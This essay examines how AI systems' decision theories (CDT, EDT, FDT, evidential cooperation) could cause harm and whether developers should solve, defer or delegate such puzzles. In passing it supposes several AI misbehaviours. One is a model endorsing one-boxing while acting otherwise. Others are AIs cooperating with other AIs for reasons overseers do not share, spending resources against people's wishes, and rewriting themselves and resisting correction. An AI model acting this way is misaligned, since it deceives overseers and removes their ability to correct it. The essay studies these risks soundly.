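Stronger models might favor EDT over CDT because they reason better. The DTBench paper considers another possibility, that all models have the same bias towards EDT and stronger ones are just better at working out which answer EDT recommends. The analysis grouped questions about the same scenario and accounted for whether each model knew what the theories recommended there. A model's general skill still predicted its attitude towards the theories, so a shared bias can't be the whole explanation.

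But knowing what CDT recommends doesn't give a model a reason to reject it. Human specialists also know what it recommends, and most of them take both boxes. The correlation between skill and attitudes is also hard to separate from changes in training. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date and capability each have a correlation of 0.97 with attitudes, so anything Anthropic changed steadily from one model to the next could produce the same pattern.

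The text that models learn from could be one such change. FDT has few defenders in academic philosophy, but many posts on LessWrong argue for it. Two companies' models name it every time, probably because both were trained on the same arguments. One of Anthropic's transcripts supports this explanation. Mythos 5 faced a version of XOR blackmail in which a company could pay $100 million or, if the rumour was true, suffer a $150 million scandal. It recognized the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favoured refusing, noted that the expected answer was no, and refused to pay. Most of DTBench's questions are original, so models can't have memorized all the answers, but they could have learned a theory from the forum and applied it.

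People often suspect that some companies train their models on Claude's outputs. If so, a view that Claude picked up from its training text would spread to models whose developers never chose that text, and a single influence could look like independent agreement across the industry.

A model might also be guessing what its developer or the questioner wants to hear. One reader of the DTBench results tested this indirectly by telling models to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position, which made a big difference even to the strongest models. Claude Fable 5 took two boxes under the reader's standard wording and one box when told to ignore philosophers. The same model named FDT, which recommends one box, every time it was asked for the best theory. So some of its answers defer to whichever experts the question brings to mind. Because the test was about philosophers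 rather than Anthropic, it doesn't show that the model was trying to please its developer.

The Kimi experiment makes the overall trend more surprising, since reinforcement learning seemed likely to push models towards CDT. One general argument for expecting this, which Anthropic mentions, is that many such algorithms select the acts that cause high reward. Perhaps developers have done little training that rewards defecting against copies, or other influences have outweighed it. Some people suspect that training with several agents produced the trend, because most of it is cooperative. It may have, but cooperative training need not favour EDT. If two copies share their points in the dilemma above, each act of cooperation adds 1 to the shared total whatever the other copy does, so even a causal decision theorist cooperates.

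Training text best explains why FDT in particular appears in the models' answers, and deference to experts explains some of the changes in those answers when questions are reworded. Better reasoning may still account for part of the trend, because the trend appears across developers and the questions are mostly new. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the forum's writing on decision theory, then checking whether the stronger ones still moved away from CDT.

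The models' statements also do not show what they would do. A system that expected a mediocre predictor to read its answers would benefit from praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions early results in which models cooperated with a copy of themselves less often than they took one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

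Counting models also exaggerates agreement. A hundred answers from Claude Fable 5 are like answers from a hundred copies of Hugh, which together count as only a few independent opinions. Models from seven companies are less alike, but they learn from overlapping text and perhaps from each other. If their answers correlate at 0.8, an illustrative figure, the seven count as about 1.2 independent opinions on whether Beauty should say one third.

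## What a wrong or unsettled answer would cost

A model's choice of the wrong decision theory in a survey can lead to harm only if the model later faces a decision on which the theories disagree and acts on its theory, despite any habits or instructions that favor another option. People would also have to miss the mistake or notice it too late.

### How often the theories disagree

CDT, EDT and FDT give the same recommendation to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because her choice gives her no evidence about the weather beyond what she has from the forecast. If nearly all decisions are like this, a wrong theory of choice does very little harm.

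Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, largely accepts this about people on Earth. He uses a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike must choose without talking to each other. Each can add $2 to every other player's winnings or $5 to her own, and cares only about her own money. If they all cooperate, each gets $38, and if they all defect, each gets $5. A player following CDT defects, while one following EDT cooperates if each of the others is at least 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects (19 × $2 × 0.13 is about $5). When Hofstadter ran a similar game with friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated, and several of the cooperators gave reasons that had nothing to do with similarity.

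Outside such games, people usually meet again and can reward or punish each other, so even a causal decision theorist has reason to cooperate. Oesterheld adds that evolution could have favoured reasoning from similarity but mostly didn't, which suggests such reasoning was of little use to our ancestors.

Voting may be an everyday case in which the theories disagree. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) discusses cases in which many contributions together produce a good outcome but a single one often makes no difference. Under EDT, your vote also counts as evidence about how people like you will vote. But the theories often agree about voting too, at least for voters who care about others. If you have a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 50 million people, your vote is worth an expected $500 to them on causal grounds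 alone.

These reassurances are weaker for software. Instances of one model are much more alike than Hofstadter's friends were, and two of them may meet only once, with no memory of each other afterwards. AI systems will probably face Newcomb-like choices more often than people do, though there seems to be no good estimate of how often.

### Copies that do not help each other

Suppose 20 instances of a model that follows causal decision theory (CDT) each work for a different client. Each instance can spend an hour fixing a different fault in software that they all use, which saves every other client $2, or spend it earning $5 for its own client. If each instance cares only about its own client, none of them fixes a fault, and each client gets $5 instead of the $38 it would get if they all did.

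This can happen only if the instances have narrow loyalties and no way of making a deal. Even under CDT, an instance that cared about all 20 clients would do the repair. Narrow loyalties are quite likely, since clients pay for loyalty. The instances are less likely to have no way of making a deal while one company runs them all, because the company can tell them to cooperate.

Armstrong makes a similar point in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011). He imagines a magical brand that makes its bearers cooperate with each other. If several agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all to take every such brand. A developer is in the ancestor's position and can build the same disposition into its systems without magic. Rival companies' systems have no common ancestor, so the error would be harder to repair between them. Armstrong also notes that it would be foolish to cooperate with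 a causal decision theorist because she is similar to you, since she would not cooperate in return. People who relied on a CDT system could therefore lose help that others were getting.

An AI that follows EDT or FDT could make the opposite error by cooperating with other AI systems for reasons its overseers do not share.

### Giving in to threats and carrying them out

Suppose someone threatens to destroy a company's records, worth $10 million, unless the AI that manages them pays $1 million. The AI thinks there is a 20% chance the person will carry out the threat if it refuses. Refusing therefore costs an expected $2 million, so the AI pays.

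If the person would have made the threat regardless of what the AI was like, paying is the better choice on every theory. Paying may be a mistake if he chose this AI because he predicted that it would pay. If AIs that pay receive ten threats in the time that AIs that refuse receive two, the payers lose $10 million and the refusers lose an expected $4 million. Refusing is the better policy whenever refusers get fewer than half as many threats as payers.

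A causal decision theorist who expects more threats can see this too, and will refuse in order to build a reputation. She goes wrong only when the threat depends on what kind of system she is and her present choice can't affect any later threat. People will probably be able to predict an AI this way, since they can test a copy. But the company would notice the missing money and could forbid payments from then on.

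An AI that commits itself to carrying out threats could do much more harm than one that makes a few needless payments. In a commitment race, where each side gains by settling its policy before the other does, two such systems could end up in a conflict that both wanted to avoid. This is less likely than the needless payments, because it requires two powerful systems that can bind themselves and whose commitments clash. But binding commitments are meant to rule out second thoughts, so neither system would stop when it saw what was happening.

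### Giving up value here for agents far away

The similarity that matters in Hofstadter's game may also extend to agents we will never meet. Oesterheld's main argument, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), runs as follows:

1. The universe is probably vast. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular model.
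2. Some of its inhabitants probably think about choices like this one much as you do, but value different things.
3. If you help their values when it costs you little, that is evidence that they help yours.
4. You should therefore do so, although no signal can ever pass between you.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little remains. She can achieve 1 more unit of what she values, or 100 units of what distant agents value, such as art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives among wonderful art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve, so both do better if each promotes what the other values.

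In his simplest calculation, n agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce b units for its own values, or c units for each of k agents picked at random from the group. If everyone helps, each agent expects n × (k/n) × c = k × c units, so helping is better whenever k × c is greater than b. When k is 1, this means giving strangers' values the same weight as your own. Even a weak correlation can matter in a large group. If your cooperation raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

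People who take evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) seriously have guessed at its value. Oesterheld estimates that acting on it is worth about as much to him as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources, according to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a list of replies to common objections. Christiano guessed that working out what ECL recommends, and whether anyone could put it into practice, might be 5–10% as valuable as solving alignment. He later thought some of the numbers behind this guess were too low.

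Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows how much depends on whom you are correlated with. In one of his examples, there are two kinds of agents with different values and equal resources. Results grow with the square root of the resources spent, so the first dollar does more than the hundredth. Let p be your credence that any other agent has the other kind of values. If every agent spends a share s of its resources on the other kind's values, you expect from each of them:

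(1 − p) × √(1 − s) + p × √s

With the best choice of s, this equals √((1 − p)² + p²), compared with 1 − p if nobody trades. The gain from trade is 41% when p is 1/2, about 5% when p is 1/4, and 0.6% when p is 1/10. It falls quickly because a lower p makes you less likely to benefit from anyone's help and reduces how much it is worth giving. The gain shrinks more slowly if the returns to spending diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

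The newest objection is that p may be very low. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Jim Buhler made a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he warned that he was stating it more strongly than he believed it. He asks whether a woman who has just had lunch is more likely to decide as she did before lunch or as a random alien who also accepts ECL does. Most people would bet on her earlier self, who shares her values and so has nothing to trade with her. Someone who tries to help distant strangers anyway may just be a "sucker".

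Oesterheld replied to an earlier version of this worry by saying that agents with all kinds of values could use the same decision theory. That seems right, but agents who share a theory can still reach different decisions. A huge number of weak correlations doesn't solve the problem either if nearly all of them are with agents who want the same things.

Even agents who want to trade need to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein suggests that they might all choose the Nash bargaining solution because it stands out, but he finds that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the deal. If the terms reflect what each side could threaten to do, some agents can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued only their own goals.

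An AI that acted on ECL might spend resources on projects that nobody on Earth had asked for. Language models' answers already favour non-causal theories, but a system that mostly follows instructions would probably not spend resources against people's wishes on that basis. The risk grows as people give AI systems more discretion. If the AI were wrong, no observation would reveal the mistake, because the distant agents could never report back.

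### A forecast based on one's own existence

An AI could also misjudge humanity's prospects. In the Doomsday argument, SSA raises the probability that humanity will end fairly soon from 5% to 98%. A government might ask an AI about a project that costs 1 unit now and returns 10 if humanity lasts. The expected return is 9.5 units at the original 5% but 0.2 at 98%, so an AI that accepted the argument would advise against the project, and against nearly everything else with slow returns.

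A government would probably catch this if the AI showed its reasoning, since a jump from 5% to 98% without any news about asteroids or wars would look odd. It would be harder to catch if the AI reported only a final probability, or if the adjustment were smaller. Officials could ask for a second forecast that leaves out the anthropic argument.

*Against Self-Location* suggests another reason to keep the two apart. It argues that, for practical purposes, a person's credences about who they are just encode their goals. A planner who wants the greatest total good over all of human history acts on the original 5%. One who wants the highest average good per person divides the project's effects by the number of people who will ever live. That number is 1,000 times greater if humanity lasts, so this planner acts as if the figure were 98%. An AI that reported only the 98% would be choosing between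 these goals for the government.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

An AI, or Hugh, might still be unsure about decision theory when a choice can't wait. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that a person should take this uncertainty into account, as she would any other. One way to do so is to weight each theory's verdict by her credence in it:

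meta expected value of an act = P(EDT) × its expected value under EDT + P(CDT) × its expected value under CDT

This matches some common intuitions. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem holds either a million doses of a life-saving cure or nothing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either a million doses and the gum or nothing. Most people would take both boxes. Neither theory gives both answers, but someone who divides her credence between them can, because the choice matters far more according to EDT in the first case and according to CDT in the second.

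In 2016, MacAskill thought this approach provided strong new arguments for preferring CDT. In 2021, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues used it in *The Evidentialist's Wager* to argue that altruists should usually follow EDT, even if they are nearly sure that CDT is correct. Oesterheld and Treutlein co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for their work on ECL.

In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

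- Under EDT, one box saves an expected 9.9 lives and two boxes save 1.1, a difference of 8.8.
- Under CDT, two boxes save exactly one more life than one box.

If your credence in EDT is only 1%, the case for one box has a weight of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, compared with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two boxes. You should then take two boxes unless something makes EDT's stakes 11.25 times as large.

Other people who face similar choices can raise EDT's stakes from 8.8 lives to the required 99. If your taking one box is evidence that another person is 1% more likely to do so, EDT's stakes grow by 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, so the increase takes 90.2 ÷ 0.088 = 1,025 such people. CDT's stakes stay at one life, because you have no causal effect on any of them. The paper cites Bostrom's estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. It would be enough for about one in ten trillion of those people to face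 such a choice and be correlated with you at this level.

This applies only to agents who care about the people far away, so a system that cared only about finishing its own task could ignore them. But an altruistic AI that was 99% sure of causal decision theory would often act like an evidential decision theorist, so its stated opinion would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Whether the stakes can be compared

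The Wager needs a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is easier than comparing moral theories, because EDT and CDT assign the same value to each outcome, including a life saved, and differ only in which probabilities they use.

Some people suspect that this unfairly favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues respond with a case in which the stakes are lower under EDT than under CDT. One box holds $10,000 for charity, and a predictor may have put $20,000 in a second. You can take both boxes or only the second. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, decides exactly as you do, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your good work. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still $10,000 better. Under EDT, taking only the second would be $9,600 better without the twin, but he reduces the difference to $4,800. MacAskill and colleagues expect such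 cases to be rare, since a person whose decisions are correlated with one other person's probably has decisions correlated with those of many.

This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but a causal decision theorist can raise a deeper objection. If you are 1% sure that a drug works, then in some possible worlds it saves lives and in others it doesn't. But the same doses are in the same boxes whether EDT or CDT is correct, so being unsure which theory is correct may not work like being unsure about the drug. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in what sense one "ought" to hedge between theories of what one ought to do.

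They also describe an infinite regress. Someone who weighs CDT against EDT is using a second theory to do it, and she should be unsure of that theory too. One rival to the second theory tells her to follow whichever of CDT and EDT she finds most likely, which would rule out hedging. They call the regress a major challenge and assume that someone will find a solution.

Hedging between decision theories can also give bad advice. When the termite letter arrives in XOR blackmail, EDT values paying $1,000 at $999,000 more than refusing. Under FDT, being someone who pays costs at most $1,000. If you weight these stakes by how likely you think each theory is, you should pay even if you find FDT 500 times as likely as EDT. This method favors the theory that assigns the largest stakes, even if assigning such large stakes is that theory's main defect.

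### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The same arithmetic works for much smaller credences. If your credence in EDT were one in a million, about 11 million correlated people would be enough for EDT to outweigh CDT, and in a large universe there might be far more. Many people think this is fanatical, since a theory you almost entirely reject determines what you do.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose you can save ten lives for certain, and someone repeatedly offers to multiply the number of lives by ten in return for a 1% reduction in your chance of success. Each trade seems worth making, but after 1,000 of them, your chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000. To avoid that result, you have to refuse an offer at some point, even though it is as good as the one you accepted before it. Wilkinson also shows that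 avoiding fanaticism can make your choices depend on remote events that you can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

The charge of fanaticism depends on your credence in EDT. About a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey would take one box, so a 20% credence in non-causal theories is not far-fetched. The charge is fairer against someone who finds EDT absurd but follows it anyway. Oesterheld points out that weak correlations are a separate matter. If you have a small and mostly independent influence on each of a billion agents, you can be nearly certain of influencing many of them. But if EDT is wrong, none of that influence counts, so adding more agents doesn't make relying on EDT any safer.

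An infinite universe makes the Wager harder to assess, because the number of lives saved is infinite whatever you do. MacAskill and colleagues compare outcomes within ever larger regions around the chooser, and the argument works on that method. But the method can rank one world above another even though the same people exist in both and each is equally well off in both.

### Errors that people can undo and errors that last

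Suppose an AI's theory reduces the value of each year's work by 2%. If people fix the error after three years, they have lost 6% of a year's work. If it lasts a century, they have lost two years' worth. Small errors can therefore add up to large losses if nobody can correct them, and correcting them takes both a sign that something is wrong and the power to change it.

| Error | How people might notice | What could make it last |
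|---|---|---|
| Instances do not help each other | Instances told to cooperate do better | The AI rewrites itself around its present theory |
| An AI gives in to threats | Payments, and more threats | It hands over something that nobody can recover |
| An AI commits to carrying out threats | Possibly only when a conflict starts | The commitment itself |
| An AI spends resources on distant agents' values | No observation would show it | Its values are fixed early |
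| An AI relies on a mistaken anthropic forecast | A forecast made without the argument differs | People miss the last chance to start a project |

Self-modification can make an error permanent even when it looks like an improvement. Oesterheld notes that a causal decision theorist would change herself to take some non-causal considerations into account, but not all of them. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) today has a causal reason to make itself cooperate with copies made from tomorrow on, because the change will affect them. It has no such reason to start cooperating with systems that already exist and will never learn of the change. If it rewrote itself this way and protected the result from further changes, it would keep treating the two groups differently even if CDT were wrong.

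Early choices about values carry a similar risk. Treutlein argues that if the gains from ECL are vast, it matters more that AI systems share the views on decision theory that people would reach on reflection. But he notes that promoting ECL could backfire by worsening other risks from advanced AI. If developers built ECL into a system before anyone had done that reflection, and the system then resisted changes, it would keep acting on a guess about what strangers in other parts of the universe want.

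Some supporters of ECL nevertheless see a reason to commit early. If a civilization learns too much about other civilizations, its choice may stop being evidence about theirs, and the gains from cooperation could shrink. The same list of replies recommends leaving the details to later generations and, for now, favouring acts that many different value systems would welcome, such as making AI systems cooperative in general. People could abandon most such acts if the argument turned out to be wrong, but they could not abandon a commitment that binds later generations.

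## Solving the puzzles first, leaving them open, or handing them to AI

People who build AI systems have to decide what to do about these possible errors while the puzzles are still open. They can try to work out the right theory of choice before they build anything very capable. They can build an AI that does what people want and leave the puzzles for later. Or they can try to build one good enough at philosophy to deal with the puzzles itself.

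The choice between these approaches matters most for decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose your shipping company and another could earn an extra $100 million a year by merging routes. Each has an AI negotiator that can sign contracts neither company can ever cancel. The other company's AI offers yours 30% of the profits permanently. It has bound itself to leave in ten minutes and never deal with your company again unless your AI signs. It also says it studied a copy of your AI before choosing these terms.

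That last claim may be a bluff. If it is true, the other AI would have offered an even split to a negotiator that it expected to refuse anything less, since half the profits are better than none. If it is false, the other AI offers everyone 30%, and refusing only loses the deal. Your company's income, in millions of dollars a year, is then:

| Your AI's policy | The other AI adapts its offer | The other AI always offers 30% |
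|---|---|---|
| Sign whatever it gets | 30 | 30 |
| Refuse anything below 50% | 50 | 0 |

Let t be the probability, before any offer arrives, that the other AI adapts its offer to your policy. In millions of dollars a year, a policy of refusing low offers is worth 50t and a policy of signing them is worth 30, so refusing is better if t is above 60%. But once the 30% offer has arrived, signing gets your company $30 million a year and refusing gets nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend signing. An updateless AI that started with t at 70% would still refuse.

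### Working out the theory first

Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which for years treated decision theory as something people should understand before they build a very capable AI. An AI that rewrites itself to follow a wrong theory could make the error permanent, so its builders have a reason to get the theory right at the start.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalls that he took up probability theory at about 20 and ran into puzzles about copying and forgetting. At about 25, he moved on to decision theory, which he thought might explain where probabilities come from and might matter for AI, but that was hard too. At about 35, he asked where decision theory comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and he did not know how that works. Someone who did know could try to build an AI that makes philosophical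 progress, without first solving each puzzle themselves. Dai also thinks that studying metaphilosophy is less likely to make things worse than any other AI-related subject he could study.

He reports little progress on it by himself, and says that 90–99% of his fellow travellers stayed behind at each step. He describes the views of four unnamed people he knows in AI safety. One expects the first advanced AI, if aligned, to create uploads (simulations of particular people) and defer to them on philosophical questions. That would be fairly close to building HCH. Another is pretty sure of an idea for making AI good at philosophy, but is too busy to write about it.

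A commenter who was building a company doubted the whole project, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He expected to learn more philosophy from running a company than from thinking alone. He also suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai said he had considered this possibility too. Another reader replied that it would make the work more important, because if there is no right method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand decisions to something smarter than they are. That is the best argument for doing at least some of this work early.

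The main weakness of solving the puzzles first is that nobody knows how long it will take, and other developers won't wait. Dai accepts this and counts the difficulty of philosophy as another reason to pause AI development. Without a pause, the puzzles have to be solved before other developers build their systems, which they can do without a theory of choice.

In the negotiation, an AI with a finished theory can decide well before noon. If its builders settled on updateless choice and the AI puts t at 70%, it refuses. But the theory doesn't supply t, which has to come from the AI's prior. And if the builders were wrong to favour updateless choice, the mistake costs your company $30 million every year. If the builders are still working on the theory, your company has no AI to send, and the other company may merge with a rival that didn't wait.

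Solving the puzzles first relies on ordinary human reflection. HCH is little help, because a good imitation of its tree would itself be a very capable AI, which the builders want to postpone. They have to assume that a few people, without copies of themselves to consult, can find the right theory and recognize it. Specialists have long disagreed about Newcomb's problem, which makes it especially doubtful that people would recognize the right theory.

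### Doing what people want and leaving the puzzles open

In April 2018, Christiano proposed a narrower aim. He wrote that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If it buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. The same goes for mistakes about morality. If you wanted an aligned AI to find out which decision theory is right, it would try, but like a human assistant it might fail.

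The builders of an AI would not have to solve Newcomb's problem if the AI tried to help, asked when it was unsure, and let people correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. People could then work on the puzzles later, with much better help. One philosopher who moved into AI safety imagines asking such an assistant about a hard question and getting back every possible view, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI tools to speed up philosophical progress and suggest that the effect could be comparable to the arrival of writing.

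Dai has several objections. A map of arguments grows very quickly. If one claim drew five replies, and each reply drew five more, the tenth round alone would contain nearly ten million arguments, so someone has to choose which parts to explore. Philosophers who have read the same arguments also often judge them differently. People with little time would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion, which the approach was supposed to leave to them.

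Human values developed in familiar conditions, and Dai also worries that a helpful AI could meanwhile change those conditions faster than people's moral thinking can adapt, for example by quickly giving them a great deal of power. The AI might also sincerely try to help by looking for good moral arguments and find ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano's virus-like answer is an extreme version of this. A person who has accepted a bad argument won't want to correct the AI that supplied it.

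Christiano originally called such problems much less urgent than alignment. He withdrew that remark in the discussion that followed, saying that a definition should not be used to rank problems and that it was not obvious to him that alignment mattered more. So he and Dai disagree less than it first seems. Christiano's definition identifies one problem to solve and does not imply that people will handle the others well.

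A defender of the definition thought that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact acts until they do. Dai asked how the AI could tell which acts those are, since whether an effect can be reversed depends on what one cares about. In the negotiation, for example, signing the contract is irreversible, but so is letting noon pass, so the AI can't choose between them by avoiding irreversible acts.

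### Problems that leaders can't see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) gives a reason to expect that people will put off philosophy for too long. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand that it is unsolved, and illegible if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but illegible problems won't stop them. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, so making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai realized that this explained why he had felt bad when Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

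One commenter doubted that leaders stop for problems they can see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders go ahead anyway, solving legible problems does not speed them up much, which weakens Dai's complaint about ordinary safety work. But then making philosophical problems legible won't slow them down much either, which weakens his proposed remedy.

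The same commenter thought most philosophical problems could wait until people have built a corrigible AI. The one major drawback he saw was that the public could replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones when correcting it. Another commenter added that corrigibility only shifts the worry to the aims of whoever controls the AI.

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, also from 2025, Dai says he feels somewhat hopeless about getting the relevant people to understand all the problems on his list. He sees some hope in future AI advisors, who might understand them. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisors would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks too few people see this as a problem.

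In the negotiation, an AI of Christiano's kind tries to reach someone at your company, explains the offer and waits for permission to sign. If nobody answers by noon, the deal is lost, just as if the AI had refused. But if the other AI really studied a copy of yours, it knows that a ten-minute deadline can't get a signature, so it has a reason to allow more time. Your company can then get some of the benefit of a commitment without anyone having decided whether to be updateless.

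If the other AI makes everyone the same offer, however, your company loses $30 million a year. Competitors who let their AIs sign would win such deals, and managers who lost a few would want to give their own AI the same power. Competition can thus force even people who meant to wait to decide about commitments in a hurry and for commercial reasons.

Leaving the puzzles open assumes that people who get good help will improve their judgment. Christiano similarly hopes that adults know how to use HCH, but Hugh's copies never outgrow the hunches he starts with. People who put off philosophical questions keep living, arguing and listening to AI systems, which could remove a bad hunch or spoil a good one.

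### When the AI can't ask

Carlsmith agrees that builders don't need to solve decision theory now, and thinks they don't even need to be confident about how they would solve it, only to take the next few steps well. The most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognize as wrong without subtle philosophy. On many other questions, an AI can ask when it is unsure.

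But he says asking sometimes fails, because people may be unable to understand the situation, there may be no time, or the way the AI explains the question may settle the answer. An AI may know that people will say yes to one description of a choice and no to another, in which case any explanation it gives will push them one way. His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI will constantly have to judge whether its way of talking to someone is manipulative, in situations with no close human precedent. He also thinks a wrong approach to decision theory could plausibly be catastrophic in conflicts and negotiations between AIs.

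For these cases, Carlsmith wants AIs to do what he calls human-like philosophy, extending human concepts to new situations in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because people who ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may extend their moral practices in different directions and still care which one an AI takes. An AI therefore needs both the ability and the disposition to reason as people would on reflection. Carlsmith is more worried about the disposition, because he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to understand human reasoning better than people do and so to have the ability.

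The match doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could still be honest in every case that matters. He proposes that developers first build AIs that are safe but not especially human-like, then use them to make progress on the harder task. Developers need to address manipulation sooner, because people will be talking to those first AIs throughout.

One reader of the essay asked what would happen if AIs became better than people at nearly everything except philosophy, by which time it might be too late to stop. The reader saw a narrow way out if the AIs noticed that they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications. In 2026, the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai on related questions, including whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably fall dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

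Your company's AI can't ask anyone in ten minutes, so on Carlsmith's approach it decides by working out what the company's owners would endorse after careful thought. But the owners might endorse different policies at different times, even if they think carefully each time. The evening before, they might want an AI that refuses low offers, but at ten to twelve, with $30 million a year available, they might want it to sign. To choose between these judgments, the AI needs a view on how updateless the owners would want to be, which is the question it was trying to answer by working out what they would endorse.

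The AI would stall if careful reflection did not lead its owners to any definite conclusion. Carlsmith allows for differences between people by treating "whose version of philosophy?" as a question like "aligned to whom?". But he assumes that where a person's reflection would lead is definite enough for an AI to follow it without the person doing the reflecting. HCH is one way to define where it would lead. If several machines satisfy that definition for the same Hugh, the AI has to pick one.

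### Training for answers that nobody can check

Developers can test a forecasting AI by waiting to see what happens, but on Newcomb's problem they can only compare an AI's answers with philosophers' opinions. Carlsmith points out that even a lasting consensus in ethics would not be "ground truth" in the way a forecasting result is. The Conceptual Reasoning Index relies mostly on one researcher's ratings of arguments, which shows how little there is to train on.

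Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, he gives roughly 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and he expects AIs to come closer than people do even if they fall short. His main argument is that people already know things they can't check, such as that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He adds that evolution didn't select people for true philosophical beliefs, yet they have some, so an AI trained to think clearly should be able to do better. He also claims to know that Sleeping Beauty's credence should be 1/3, though many philosophers would say they don't know the answers to questions like this.

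Bentham's Bulldog bases his plan on the observation that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the graders agree with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. He accepts that this process might produce several equally skilled philosophers who disagree, such as an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian. Small errors could also add up. If each round had a 90% chance of rewarding better reasoning over more persuasive reasoning, all ten of ten rounds would go right only about 35% of the time.

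He thinks another plan, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, with some giving more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. They would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask those AIs about philosophy.

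This could work well for questions about how to weigh evidence. It is much less promising for theories of choice, because a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT can make identical forecasts and prove the same theorems. If the developers had both play Newcomb's problem against a real predictor, the follower of EDT would probably win more money. But this repeats the argument from riches, so two-boxers would not accept it as evidence for EDT.

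Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting conclusions that very different methods reach independently. That is sensible if the methods are independent, but AIs that learned from the same posts about decision theory are not independent of each other. In the negotiation, your company could put the offer to ten such AIs and have an answer in seconds. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether a majority is enough if, for example, seven would refuse and three would sign, and whether the minority's arguments count for more if they come from the better forecasters. The company might also never find out whether the AIs chose well. If your AI refuses and the other AI leaves at noon, the other AI may have made everyone the same offer, or it may have adapted its offer but misjudged your AI.

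The ladder and HCH both depend on people recognizing good arguments that they could not have found alone. This is a safe assumption for proofs, but even specialists disagree about which arguments are good on Newcomb's problem. An AI would train its successors to take both boxes if it graded like the majority of specialists, and to take one if it graded like the minority.

Adelstein told Forethought in an interview that he thinks handing important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. The interview also considered whether people should be able to reverse the handover. Being able to reverse it would protect people against much bad philosophy, since they could replace an AI whose judgments they came to regret, but it would not release your company from the contract. An AI that people can overrule would still need a separate limit on what it may sign, and its builders would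 have to choose that limit before they knew which theory was right.
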